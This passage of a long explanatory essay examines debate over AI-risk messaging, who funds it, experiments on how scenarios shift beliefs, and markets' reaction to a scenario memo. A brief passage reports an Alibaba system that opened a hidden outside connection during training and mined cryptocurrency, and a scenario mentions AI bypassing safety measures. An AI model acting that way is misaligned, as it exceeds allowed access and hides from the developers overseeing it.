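Steven Levy, Wired's editor at large, attended the New York presentation and called his article "How to Start an AI Panic". He compared the tone of *The Social Dilemma* to that of *Reefer Madness*, a lurid 1930s film about marijuana. The Daily Beast adds that opening with nuclear weapons frightens an audience before anyone has weighed risks against benefits. It also lists past alarms that did harm, such as opposition to nuclear power, which kept countries burning coal.

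In the Masters of Scale interview, Raskin replies that he wants to create clarity, not fear. He denies being against AI, and runs a project that uses it to decode animal communication. The Center for Humane Technology has also answered the complaint that it warns without offering solutions. In *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, its policy staff present seven principles, with proposals for laws, social norms and product design.

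A well-meant warning can still cause fear out of proportion to the evidence, as happened with the survey. But a warning can also be frightening because the facts are. The Daily Beast's argument depends on which examples it chose. Its list of false alarms leaves out leaded petrol and asbestos, where the people who raised the alarm were right and others died because of the delay in acting.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, argues more broadly in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that every important new technology, from electric light to the internet, sets off a moral panic. He concedes that this doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. But if people panic about safe and dangerous technologies alike, a panic about AI isn't evidence either way. The essayist Alan Jacobs, in notes on a copy of Andreessen's piece, asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted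 bad effects from a technology, and why those people are missing from the archive of false alarms that Andreessen cites.

Andreessen then questions motives, using a distinction from Prohibition, when Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers wanted to profit from selling it illegally. In AI, he says, the Baptists are true believers and the bootleggers are company heads who want rules that keep out competitors. He adds that anyone who takes a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger too. As an example of such an activist group, he links to the Center's podcast version of "The AI Dilemma".

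He argues that AI is mathematics and code, has no goals and will not come alive any more than a toaster will. Jacobs notes that the same code is described as "infinitely compassionate" a few pages earlier. More importantly, a system can act against its owner's wishes whether or not it is alive or wants anything. In Raskin's account, a system at the Chinese company Alibaba opened a hidden connection to the outside during training and began mining cryptocurrency, and a security team had to find it.

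Andreessen also reasonably asks what would falsify the fear. A remark about friends who don't expect their children to reach high school doesn't include such a test. *AI 2027* does better than most campaign material, because its writers dated their predictions and later graded them.

### Present harms

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, worry that nightmare scenarios about AI could draw attention away from harms that are already happening, though they do not want to dismiss the scenarios entirely. *AI Risks*, published on Schneier on Security in October 2023, divides the people arguing about AI into doomsayers, who fear extinction; reformers, who point to racist policing software and badly paid data workers; and warriors, who fear China. Schneier and Sanders side mostly with the reformers. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International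 Studies, a Washington think tank, takes a similar view in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He thinks the real problems are how to share out new wealth and ease people into new jobs, and that talk of apocalypse does not solve them.

Schneier and Sanders's essay tied concern about extinction to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. A reader pointed out in the comments that many forecasters by then expected human-level AI within about ten years, so people could worry about it for the same reasons as anything else that might happen in their lifetime. This reply has become stronger as forecasts have moved earlier. It does not answer the whole objection, because legislators have limited time even for urgent problems. Experiments are needed to test whether warnings about extinction actually reduce concern about present harms.

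The organisations no longer divide as neatly as they did in 2023. The Center for Humane Technology's *AI in Society* lists loss of control as one of five concerns, alongside relationships, work, the concentration of power and the loss of a shared sense of what is true. The Center also supports lawsuits over chatbots that imitate people. In March 2026, juries in two trials found Meta and Google liable for harmful product designs, and Raskin testified in one of those trials. Such lawsuits don't depend on the Center's theory of common knowledge, because one verdict can change a company's incentives even if its rivals have learned nothing.

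Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, has moved from the reformers' side. When company heads called for a pause in September 2026, its director, Evan Greer, said that people should not trust these "self-interested billionaires" but should believe them about the danger. She asked for strict regulation that holds companies accountable for harm already done and prevents more. Schneier and Sanders had allowed for such a position when they wrote that a civilisation ought to be able to tackle more than one problem at a time.

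### Who pays

Much of this work depends on a few donors. Vitalik Buterin, who criticised the race ending of *AI 2027*, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has been the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. It mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found the Future of Life Institute and has funded many safety groups. He also led Anthropic's first large investment round.

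Tallinn's investment gives Andreessen's suspicion some basis, since a donor with shares in Anthropic could profit from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. But on that theory the groups should be asking for expensive licences, whereas several of them want to prohibit superintelligence, which would cost Anthropic's shareholders a great deal. The theory fits some company heads better. In 2023 Schneier and Sanders suspected that the regulations Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg supported would protect the largest firms.

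When the same few donors have chosen to fund a dozen organisations that repeat a warning, the public may mistake it for a dozen independent judgements. Groups that depend on one donor may also hesitate to say that the donor's main worry is exaggerated. Small donations would reduce this dependence, but the most frightening appeals would raise the most money.

The opposite message has rich backers too. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, reports Andreessen saying he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. Like "The AI Dilemma", it was advocacy aimed at lawmakers. The technology newsletter Disconnect noted that Andreessen's firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before it turned to AI. By July 2025 people who shared Andreessen's outlook held senior posts. Fortune (2025) described the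 signing of President Trump's AI plan as a victory lap for the "accelerationists", led in Washington by the investor David Sacks. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI who attended the signing, had been a partner at Andreessen's firm.

A month later, Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political action committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. That is over twelve times the cost of the "Protect What's Human" adverts, though the comparison is loose because the Future of Life Institute also spends money on other things. A voter in a contested district could easily hear more from the industry than from its critics.

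The industry's side also has a frightening scenario. According to Dawn, critics in Silicon Valley and the White House say that the Future of Life Institute's "doomerism" will slow innovation and let China win the AI race. Andreessen ends his essay with the same threat, which he calls the greatest risk of all. He gives no probability for it and does not say what would show it to be false, although he had asked that of the people he calls Baptists.

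## What scenarios and warnings do to people's beliefs

Campaigners and the investors who oppose them both spend millions of dollars on the assumption that alarming accounts of the future change people's minds. Researchers have only partly tested this. Very few studies show people a full scenario. Most use a short warning, such as a headline or an article, and ask for opinions straight afterwards.

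### Thirty-two people and five futures

GO-Science came closest to testing a scenario set on the public. It commissioned the research company Thinks to discuss its first five scenarios for 2030 with 32 people in three places. Thinks chose people with varied backgrounds and opinions about AI, and each attended two workshops. At the first, in person, they considered how much safety, capability, widespread use and constraints on AI mattered, discussed summaries of the scenarios, and then reconsidered their priorities. At the second, online, they reviewed the researchers' analysis of the risks and opportunities and discussed who should deal with them.

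| Scenario | How plausible participants found it | How they reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Largely plausible, and some thought it had already begun | Frightened by the chaos |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Inevitable, including the public backlash | Worried about inequality, though a few saw only teething problems |
| AI "Wild West" | Somewhat plausible if the government regulates badly | Powerless |
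| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Opinions differed | Scared of the unknown |
| AI Disappoints | Opinions differed, and some recalled earlier hype that came to nothing | Relieved |

Participants preferred the AI Disappoints scenario. One said that in it "society is still here, and jobs are still here", and some would have accepted a lot of wasted investment to avoid the dangers in the other four scenarios. This is weak evidence that people want AI to stall, because GO-Science had not included a scenario in which AI went well.

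Participants also found risks easier to picture than benefits. They could easily describe mass unemployment, fraud and the loss of skills, but had trouble grasping or valuing the main opportunities. GO-Science attributes this partly to its own scenarios, which emphasised problems. Facilitators explained this emphasis at the start and again during the session, but that didn't give participants a fuller picture of the benefits. The scenarios can't fully explain the difference, though, because participants expressed more worry than excitement before seeing any of them.

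Medicine seems to have been an exception. Workshop participants mentioned vaccines and cures without much difficulty, and Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) found in *When Will AI Transform Society?* that 82.6 percent of 1,026 Swedes expected AI to bring medical breakthroughs. People may find it easier to picture a cure for a disease that a relative has had than to picture "productivity". Both groups had some prompting, though, since the survey named medical breakthroughs and the workshop materials mentioned improvements in medicine.

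The wording of the scenarios may also have affected participants' reactions. In GO-Science's main summary of the Knife's Edge scenario, one system may have become so capable that nobody can evaluate it for every use. In the summary that accompanies the participants' reactions, the system may be able to bypass its safety measures, which is considerably more alarming. One participant feared that AI would outsmart people and get past security. If the workshops used the second summary, the clause about bypassing safety measures may have caused some of the fear.

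GO-Science doesn't say how many people held each view, and 32 participants would be too few for meaningful percentages. No comparison group discussed AI without the five scenarios, so nobody can tell how much the scenarios changed participants' views.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Schneier and Sanders worried that nightmare scenarios would draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis. In 2023, the editors of the journal Nature expressed the same concern in the headline "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that quotes the headline, disputes their argument.

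*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. In one version, such talk makes AI seem more powerful, which attracts investment, and the excitement then draws attention away from those harms. Either step could fail. Investment and fear both grew after ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT may have caused both. More investment in AI also may not reduce concern about biased software, since a company that sells more AI products has more reason to worry about embarrassing failures. The argument looks stronger when applied to technology executives who resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves, which could well delay action on present harms.

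Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis on individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Except for a control group that read nothing, participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to humanity's existence, its current harms, or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

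The headlines about extinction made catastrophe more credible, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of present harms also rose in the first experiment, by 0.18 points, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms.

The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi were testing many hypotheses, which makes a few chance results likely, and after they corrected for this the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, the same rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that chance could easily explain. The figures for that experiment imply a margin of error of about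 0.3 points either way, so a large distraction effect looks unlikely, but a fall of up to about 0.2 points remains possible.

Participants in all the groups remained more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. They thought AI was more capable of causing present harms and more likely to cause them, but they expected both kinds of harm to matter about equally if they happened.

Ratings are an imperfect measure of distraction, because a participant can give two problems nine out of ten each, while a legislator with one free afternoon has to choose between them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accept that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open whether it happens in institutions, funding and regulation. Researchers could look for it there by counting, for example, the hours of committee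 hearings or the number of grants that went to each problem before and after a prominent warning.

### A talk and an article

Studies without a control group tend to report more striking effects. In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. He then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of the university's physics department, who raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

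Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked attendees how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 of roughly 180 attendees who answered both before and after the event, the median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent.

The 20-point rise in the median exaggerates the change. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares represented each range by its midpoint, so the median jumps 20 points when the middle person moves from "40–60%" to "60–80%". The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

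| Familiarity with the topic | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' views shifted most, perhaps because the arguments were new to them. The pattern may also arise partly because Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone whose opinion had just changed might conclude that they had known little beforehand, while someone whose opinion hadn't changed might feel that they already knew the arguments. The fall among experts comes from just two people.

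The audience was also unusual in starting at a median of 50 percent, while the median AI researcher answering a similar question in 2023 had given 5 percent. Forty people completed only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unconvinced, the results would overstate how much the whole audience was persuaded. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. Without a comparison group, that pressure can't be separated from a real change of mind. One of the paper's two authors was the speaker, whose book the event was about.

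Advocates have run similar tests. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of existential risks, has surveyed people before and after they saw news items and videos. Noah Wilson, who wants more public communication about AI safety, reports a pilot study in which 52 percent of people became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading one three-minute article. But participants in such tests can usually guess what answer the researcher hopes for. A control group that read something else would show how much of the change came from the article.

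### What a packet of warnings changes

Reading about AI catastrophe produced more mixed results in an experiment by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* The experiment mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers, and found that it made little or no difference. To check that reading could change opinions at all in a single session, the researchers gave another group of 100 people a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three published articles, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. In this group, 97 people passed a comprehension test.

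Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means the results are ten times as probable if the packet had an effect as if it had none. Opinions of AI's overall impact on society became more negative, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, and confidence in safety testing fell, with a factor of about 37. The packet had little or no effect on whether people expected AI to replace human workers. The results were inconclusive about whether it changed people's views on whether humans might lose control of AI, a central worry in such warnings.

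Only the first of these results is well supported, because Hou and colleagues asked the same question about society before and after the packet, but different questions about safety testing and loss of control. If the later questions about testing invited more doubt, confidence would have appeared to fall even if the packet had no effect. The other groups answered the same questions, so a comparison with them could have removed this problem, but the Doomsday analysis looked only at changes within its own group.

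A warning may therefore make people feel worse about AI without convincing them of its particular claim. That might satisfy campaigners, but it shouldn't satisfy someone trying to help the public understand a scenario, because a reader who concludes only that "AI is bad" cannot judge which policy would prevent the danger it describes.

### Experts who barely moved

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate-level experience of AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Participants rated nine statements, such as "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading one of four texts.

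One text came from "Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner extrapolates AI progress and describes a race to superintelligence. Field chose it as a vivid scenario set in the near future. The others were computer scientist Stuart Russell's explanation of the alignment problem, Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies, and, as a baseline, a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction.

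Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the vivid scenario had no more effect than the magazine article. Field suggests that experts hold one of two stable views, seeing AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent they may not be able to control. A few pages are unlikely to move anyone from one view to the other.

The study was too small to rule out that experts are as easy to influence as anyone else. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups of that size, a simple comparison of answers has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, or roughly one point out of five on Field's scale. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment moved people by about a quarter of a point. Comparing each expert's answers before and after reading makes a study more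 sensitive, but probably not enough to detect an effect that small.

Russell's text was the most convincing to its readers. One respondent complained that a text drew conclusions from expected orders-of-magnitude improvements, which are central to Aschenbrenner's essay, and another objected to naive extrapolation from a graph. So a detailed argument can get expert critics to say which step they reject, as defenders of detailed AI stories hope.

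### Close dates and personal stories

Dated timelines such as *AI 2027* place a catastrophe only a few years away, which might make readers more willing to support action. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of dates on 2,440 American adults. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), one group read that transformative AI would cause job losses in 2026, a second group was given 2030 and a third 2060, while a control group got no such message.

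The earlier dates generally caused no more concern than the later ones. Each of the three messages raised concern about unemployment, but none increased support for a basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. In UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation stubborn.

Dates may still matter in a scenario. The participants read a short statement about jobs, whereas *AI 2027* describes the steps that lead to its date. They also read it in March 2024, when 2026 may have seemed too soon to believe. But the experiment is a reason to doubt that changing "2060" to "2030" on a leaflet would win many votes.

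A story about the reader's own life may make a risk feel closer than a date does. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes software that uses AI to help people write about their lives as if a policy risk had already happened. The AI suggested concrete details, and participants added their own perspective and feelings. There were two experiments, one on cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and one on attacks on satellites (894 people). In both, the risk felt closer to people who had written such a story than to those who had read an expert's account, by a little under 0.4 standard deviations. The difference was at least 0.8 standard deviations when the comparison was with people who had written about something unrelated.

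However, feeling close to a risk does not necessarily lead people to want a policy against it. Menon and Zhang note that many earlier studies also found this. The same difficulty would apply to Harris's common knowledge, because people can all agree that a danger is near without agreeing on what to do.

Stories that contrast a good future with a bad one may also make the good one seem less likely. In a climate experiment with 1,654 people, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), participants who read narrative messages felt worse about a future without climate action and better about one with it. But they considered the good future less likely than the control group did. If people support a policy partly because they expect it to succeed, the contrast could weaken their support. This is a concern for anyone who presents AI's future as a choice between a disaster and a narrow path,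 though nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with AI.

### Why a detailed story seems likely

Psychologists studied how stories distort judgements of probability long before anyone wrote scenarios about AGI. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. They asked half of them how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and asked the other half about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, since it includes the first. Yet the average estimate was 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together, and 0.14 percent for the suspension alone.

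Tversky and Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy. The best-known example is Linda, a fictional woman who studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Critics have argued that people may take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make their answer reasonable. That can't explain the result in Istanbul, where each forecaster saw only one version and had nothing to compare it with. Mentioning the invasion seems to have made it easier to see how the two countries might break off relations, because it supplied a cause.

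A scenario supplies causes at every step, so its readers may make the same error many times. People commit the conjunction fallacy less often when they think about numbers of cases. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65 percent of people made the error when asked what percentage of men in a health survey fitted each description, but only 25 percent did when asked how many of 100 men did. A scenario writer could therefore ask readers to picture 100 possible futures and count those in which the spies steal the model, then those in which they steal it and a race follows.

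Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group gave its imagined winner better chances than the other group did. Imagination can affect behaviour too. In a 1982 study by Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter, residents of an Arizona city either heard about the advantages of cable television or imagined themselves enjoying them. About 47 percent of those who imagined the advantages later subscribed, compared with about 20 percent of those who only heard about them.

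Imagining an event can make it seem more or less likely, depending on how easy it is to imagine. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues asked some students to imagine catching an invented disease and others only to read about it. When the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, the students who imagined the disease thought they were more likely to catch it than the others did. Imagining the disease made catching it seem less likely when the symptoms were obscure, such as an inflamed liver.

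This may help to explain the British workshops. If participants could easily picture losing a job but not an economy with far higher productivity, trying to imagine both would have made job loss seem more likely and the productive economy less likely. It also means vivid writing doesn't always make a future more credible. Readers can easily picture an AI running a cloned-voice fraud but not one designing its successor in a private language, so they might dismiss the stranger parts of a scenario however well the author argues for them.

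### Several futures at once

Publishing several scenarios may keep readers from fixating on one, but it can also lead them to overestimate the scenarios' combined probability. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his long-running study of expert predictions, found this problem in exercises he describes in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Specialists on Canada and Japan considered several ways in which each country's future might develop, imagined how each could come about, and estimated its probability. Only one of the futures could happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but they came to much more.

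The most flexible thinkers, whom Tetlock calls foxes, inflated their estimates the most. In his wider research, foxes made better forecasts than experts who relied on one big idea. But in the scenario exercises, their open-mindedness made their forecasts less accurate, because they could find something plausible in every story.

The mechanism is similar to one that Tversky and Derek Koehler described in 1994. When they asked people what share of American deaths had natural causes, the average answer was 58 percent. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the answers added up to 73 percent. Describing the parts of a possibility brings more of it to mind, and a set of scenarios describes the future in parts. GO-Science and the Centre for Future Generations attach no probabilities to their scenarios, so readers have no total that might alert them to overestimates.

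People also give too little weight to whatever a list omits. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed several major causes, people should have moved all of that probability to the category "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. Readers of five AI scenarios probably also underestimate the chance of a future outside those five.

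Other experiments support the use of several scenarios. Paul Schoemaker, a scholar of business strategy who had worked with Shell's planners, reported in 1993 that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working through multiple scenarios. That is an improvement, because people's ranges are usually much too narrow. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995) found that people who explained why an outcome might happen then thought it more likely. Explaining a different outcome as well reduced this bias, even when the second outcome wasn't the opposite of the first.

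The evidence from practitioners is less favourable. In field experiments published in 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues asked transport experts to judge long-term investments in light of several scenarios. The experts did not become more or less confident overall, but they changed their opinion of an investment according to how well it did in each scenario, and they came to prefer more flexible options. A planner could reasonably regard that preference as a success, since a flexible investment is useful even to someone who remains overconfident.

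These findings can both be true, because Schoemaker measured how wide a range of futures people would consider, while Tetlock measured how much probability they gave to each one. Someone can become less sure of their favourite future and still overrate all the alternatives. For example, a person who gives five mutually exclusive futures 40, 35, 30, 25 and 20 percent has been open-minded, but the probabilities add up to 150 percent. Dividing each by 1.5 lowers the favourite to about 27 percent and the least likely future to about 13. The numbers are then consistent but may still be inaccurate, because the person may have inflated some futures more than others or forgotten a sixth.

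Readers of scenario sets could therefore consider all the futures first, to widen their expectations, and then adjust their probabilities to add up to 100 percent, including a share for "none of these". This works only for futures that exclude one another, such as GO-Science's three trajectories for AI capability.

### The missing experiment on *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is the most widely read AI scenario and the most obvious one to test. By December 2025, the 80,000 Hours video about it had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time, or a little over nine minutes per view. It has since passed 10 million views. On average, viewers saw 29 percent of the video, so many probably never reached the ending. About 97 percent of those who clicked "like" or "dislike" chose "like", but that mostly reflects people who enjoyed the video enough to react.

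80,000 Hours says it has no good data on who watches the video or whether it changes what they do. Some commenters found the video alarmist or too speculative, or thought it was wrong to present the United States and China as rivals. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* claims that most readers take the story as a recommendation, and as a warning about competition with China more than about unsafe AI. If so, they took away something quite different from what the writers intended. But the claim is an impression, and nobody seems to have surveyed readers to check it.

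A search found no experiments comparing people who read or watched *AI 2027* with people who did not. Research on political messages is a partial substitute. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two large experiments in which people were more likely to believe an event took place if they saw it on video than if they read about it. But video was only slightly better than text at changing attitudes. A film of an AI takeover can't show a real event, so even the advantage in believability may not apply to it.

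According to a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects, funders spend millions on videos and podcasts about AI safety without a consistent way to measure which of them change minds. In June 2026, researchers registered a relevant experiment, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, which randomly assigns people to one of three video conditions. It asks them about jobs, redistribution and AI regulation, and records whether they sign up to improve their skills, so it measures a small action as well as opinions.

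A direct test of how *AI 2027* affects beliefs would need about four groups. One could watch the video, another could read the same argument without a story, a third could read several contrasting scenarios, and a fourth could read something unrelated. Researchers would ask all of them for probabilities and policy preferences, check whether they had taken the story for a forecast, and question them again a month later. They would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between two groups. Hou and colleagues paid their participants $16.50 for a session that lasted 38 minutes on average, slightly longer than the video. At that rate, paying participants for the first session would cost about $16,500, roughly a tenth of what 80,000 Hours spent making the video.

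## How markets and governments have reacted to scenarios

An experiment can show what one reader believes after reading a scenario, but not how thousands of investors react when they read the same scenario over a weekend, or how a vice president reacts to one. Those reactions matter because they can change the future that the scenario describes.

### Predictions that change what happens

In 1948 the American sociologist Robert Merton described a financially sound bank that fails because of a rumour that it is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank, like any other, does not keep enough cash to repay everyone at once. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He also recognised the opposite case, in which a prediction leads people to prevent what it describes. For example, a flood forecast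 can look wrong afterwards because residents responded to it by building a wall that kept the water out.

Sociologists later applied the idea to technology. Harro van Lente argued in the 1990s that once companies and funders accept a promise about a technology, they start to treat the promise as a target. The usual example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Chip companies planned for the next doubling because each expected its rivals to reach it. In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), Donald MacKenzie described a similar effect in finance. A formula for pricing options at first fitted prices in Chicago poorly. The fit improved once traders began to use the formula, then worsened after the crash of 1987.

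AI scenarios could help bring about the futures they describe or help prevent them. A government that reads about a race with China may race harder, or it may negotiate to avoid the ending. The AI Futures Project denies that *AI 2027* was meant as a self-fulfilling prophecy, and there is no reason to doubt this. But a scenario can have effects its writers didn't intend, just as the depositors in Merton's example caused a bank failure they didn't want. Later events may not reveal a scenario's effect. If the United States and China signed a treaty tomorrow, the race ending would not happen, but nobody could tell from that alone whether the scenario had been wrong or had helped bring about the treaty.

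### A memo from June 2028

The fastest known reaction to an AI scenario came from the stock market. On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay in the form of a memo dated 30 June 2028. In the memo, American unemployment has just reached 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38 percent below its October 2026 peak. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". The investor Alap Shah contributed the idea and is credited as co-author.

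What makes the story unusual is that AI causes the crisis by working well. The central loop has four steps:

1. AI agents become good enough at office work for companies to lay people off, and profits rise.
2. The people who lose their jobs take worse-paid work and spend less, while colleagues who still have jobs save more in case they are next.
3. Companies that sell to consumers lose revenue, so they cut costs by replacing more of their own staff with AI.
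4. The money they spend on AI helps to make it better and cheaper, and another round of layoffs begins.

Other mechanisms in the scenario reinforce this loop. The software company ServiceNow charges by the number of users, so when its customers cut 15 percent of their staff, they cancel 15 percent of their licences. AI agents shop for consumers, comparing every delivery app and avoiding credit card fees, which ruins businesses that depend on customers' habits or impatience. Software companies then default on loans from private funds, some of which invested the savings of life insurance customers. By the summer of 2028, investors are asking whether well-paid professionals can repay their share of $13 trillion in mortgages. The government needs to support more people while collecting less income tax.

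Citrini Research describes this as a loop "with no natural brake", which is a stronger claim than the steps support. Suppose the lost spending from every 100 layoffs causes another 50. Those cause 25 more, and so on, for a total of 200. That would be a bad recession, but it would end. The layoffs would continue indefinitely only if each round were at least as large as the one before.

One of the essay's figures also needs more support. In the story, white-collar workers account for about 75 percent of discretionary spending, and a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment cuts total discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. If the people laid off were average white-collar workers, the direct loss could be at most 1.5 percent (2 percent of 75 percent), even if they stopped all such spending. A larger loss requires that the layoffs hit the highest earners or that frightened colleagues also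 cut back. Both happen in the story, but the colleagues' fear could ease quickly if the layoffs slowed.

### What happened on Monday

The S&P 500 fell 1.0 percent the next day, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 822 points, or 1.7 percent, according to CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in GoLocalProv's *U.S.: Dow Plummets, It May Have Been Caused By One AI Warning*, reported sharp falls in the shares of many companies the essay named, including Visa, Mastercard, DoorDash, ServiceNow and the investment firm Blackstone. DoorDash fell more than 6.5 percent, according to The Edge Singapore. The financial news service Briefing.com listed other large falls in its *Stock Market Update*, and some of the other pressures on those companies.

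| Company | Fall | Possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.1% | Anthropic's announcement that Claude can modernise COBOL, an old programming language run mainly on IBM computers |
| KKR | 8.9% | The essay's story about private loans, and news the week before that a similar firm, Blue Owl, was limiting withdrawals |
| Capital One | 8.8% | Fear that AI would reduce spending by high earners |
| American Express | 7.2% | Fear that AI would reduce spending by high earners |

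IBM had the largest fall of the four, and it also had news of its own. The Dow is calculated from share prices, and a one-dollar change in any member's price moved it by about six points. IBM's fall of almost $34 a share therefore took about 200 points off the index, a quarter of the Dow's total fall.

Tariffs were another possible cause. The Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs on the Friday, and on the Saturday he raised their temporary replacement from 10 to 15 percent. Investors had also been selling software shares for weeks. SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues* (2026) traces the falls to 30 January, when Anthropic released add-ons that let Claude do sales, marketing and project management work. On 12 February, ten days before the essay, fears about AI helped push the S&P 500 down by 1.6 percent (Fortune, 2026), a larger fall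 than the one after the essay.

The timing on Monday doesn't isolate the essay's effect either. Steve Sosnick of the brokerage Interactive Brokers relays the view that the essay was the immediate cause (*Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, 2026), but he also notes that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and briefly rose before it fell. Investors frightened by the essay on Sunday night should have sold at the opening. But so should investors frightened by the tariffs, which had been public since Saturday, and an essay can take a morning to spread.

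The best evidence for the essay's influence is which shares fell. Fear about high earners' spending, which matches a step in Citrini's story, is a more obvious reason to sell shares in a credit card company or a food delivery app than a tariff on imported goods. American Express fell about six percentage points more than the market. Some of that gap would probably have appeared on any day when investors worried about AI, because Citrini had chosen companies that looked vulnerable. The essay probably accounts for a good part of the fall in some of the companies it named, but only a small part of the fall in the whole market.

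Accounts differed on how much the essay contributed to the sell-off. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said the sell-off "may have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The Kent Clark Center, which surveys economists, called the essay "one catalyst" in *A New Kind of AI Worry*. Other outlets wrote without qualification that the essay had triggered the sell-off, much as speakers had dropped the caveats from the survey of AI researchers.

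### Why an essay without news could move prices

The essay contained no new facts about DoorDash or American Express, but it might still move their shares. One reason is that an investor who thought Citrini's story was nonsense might sell on Monday morning, expecting others to believe it. John Maynard Keynes described this kind of reasoning in 1936, when he compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick.

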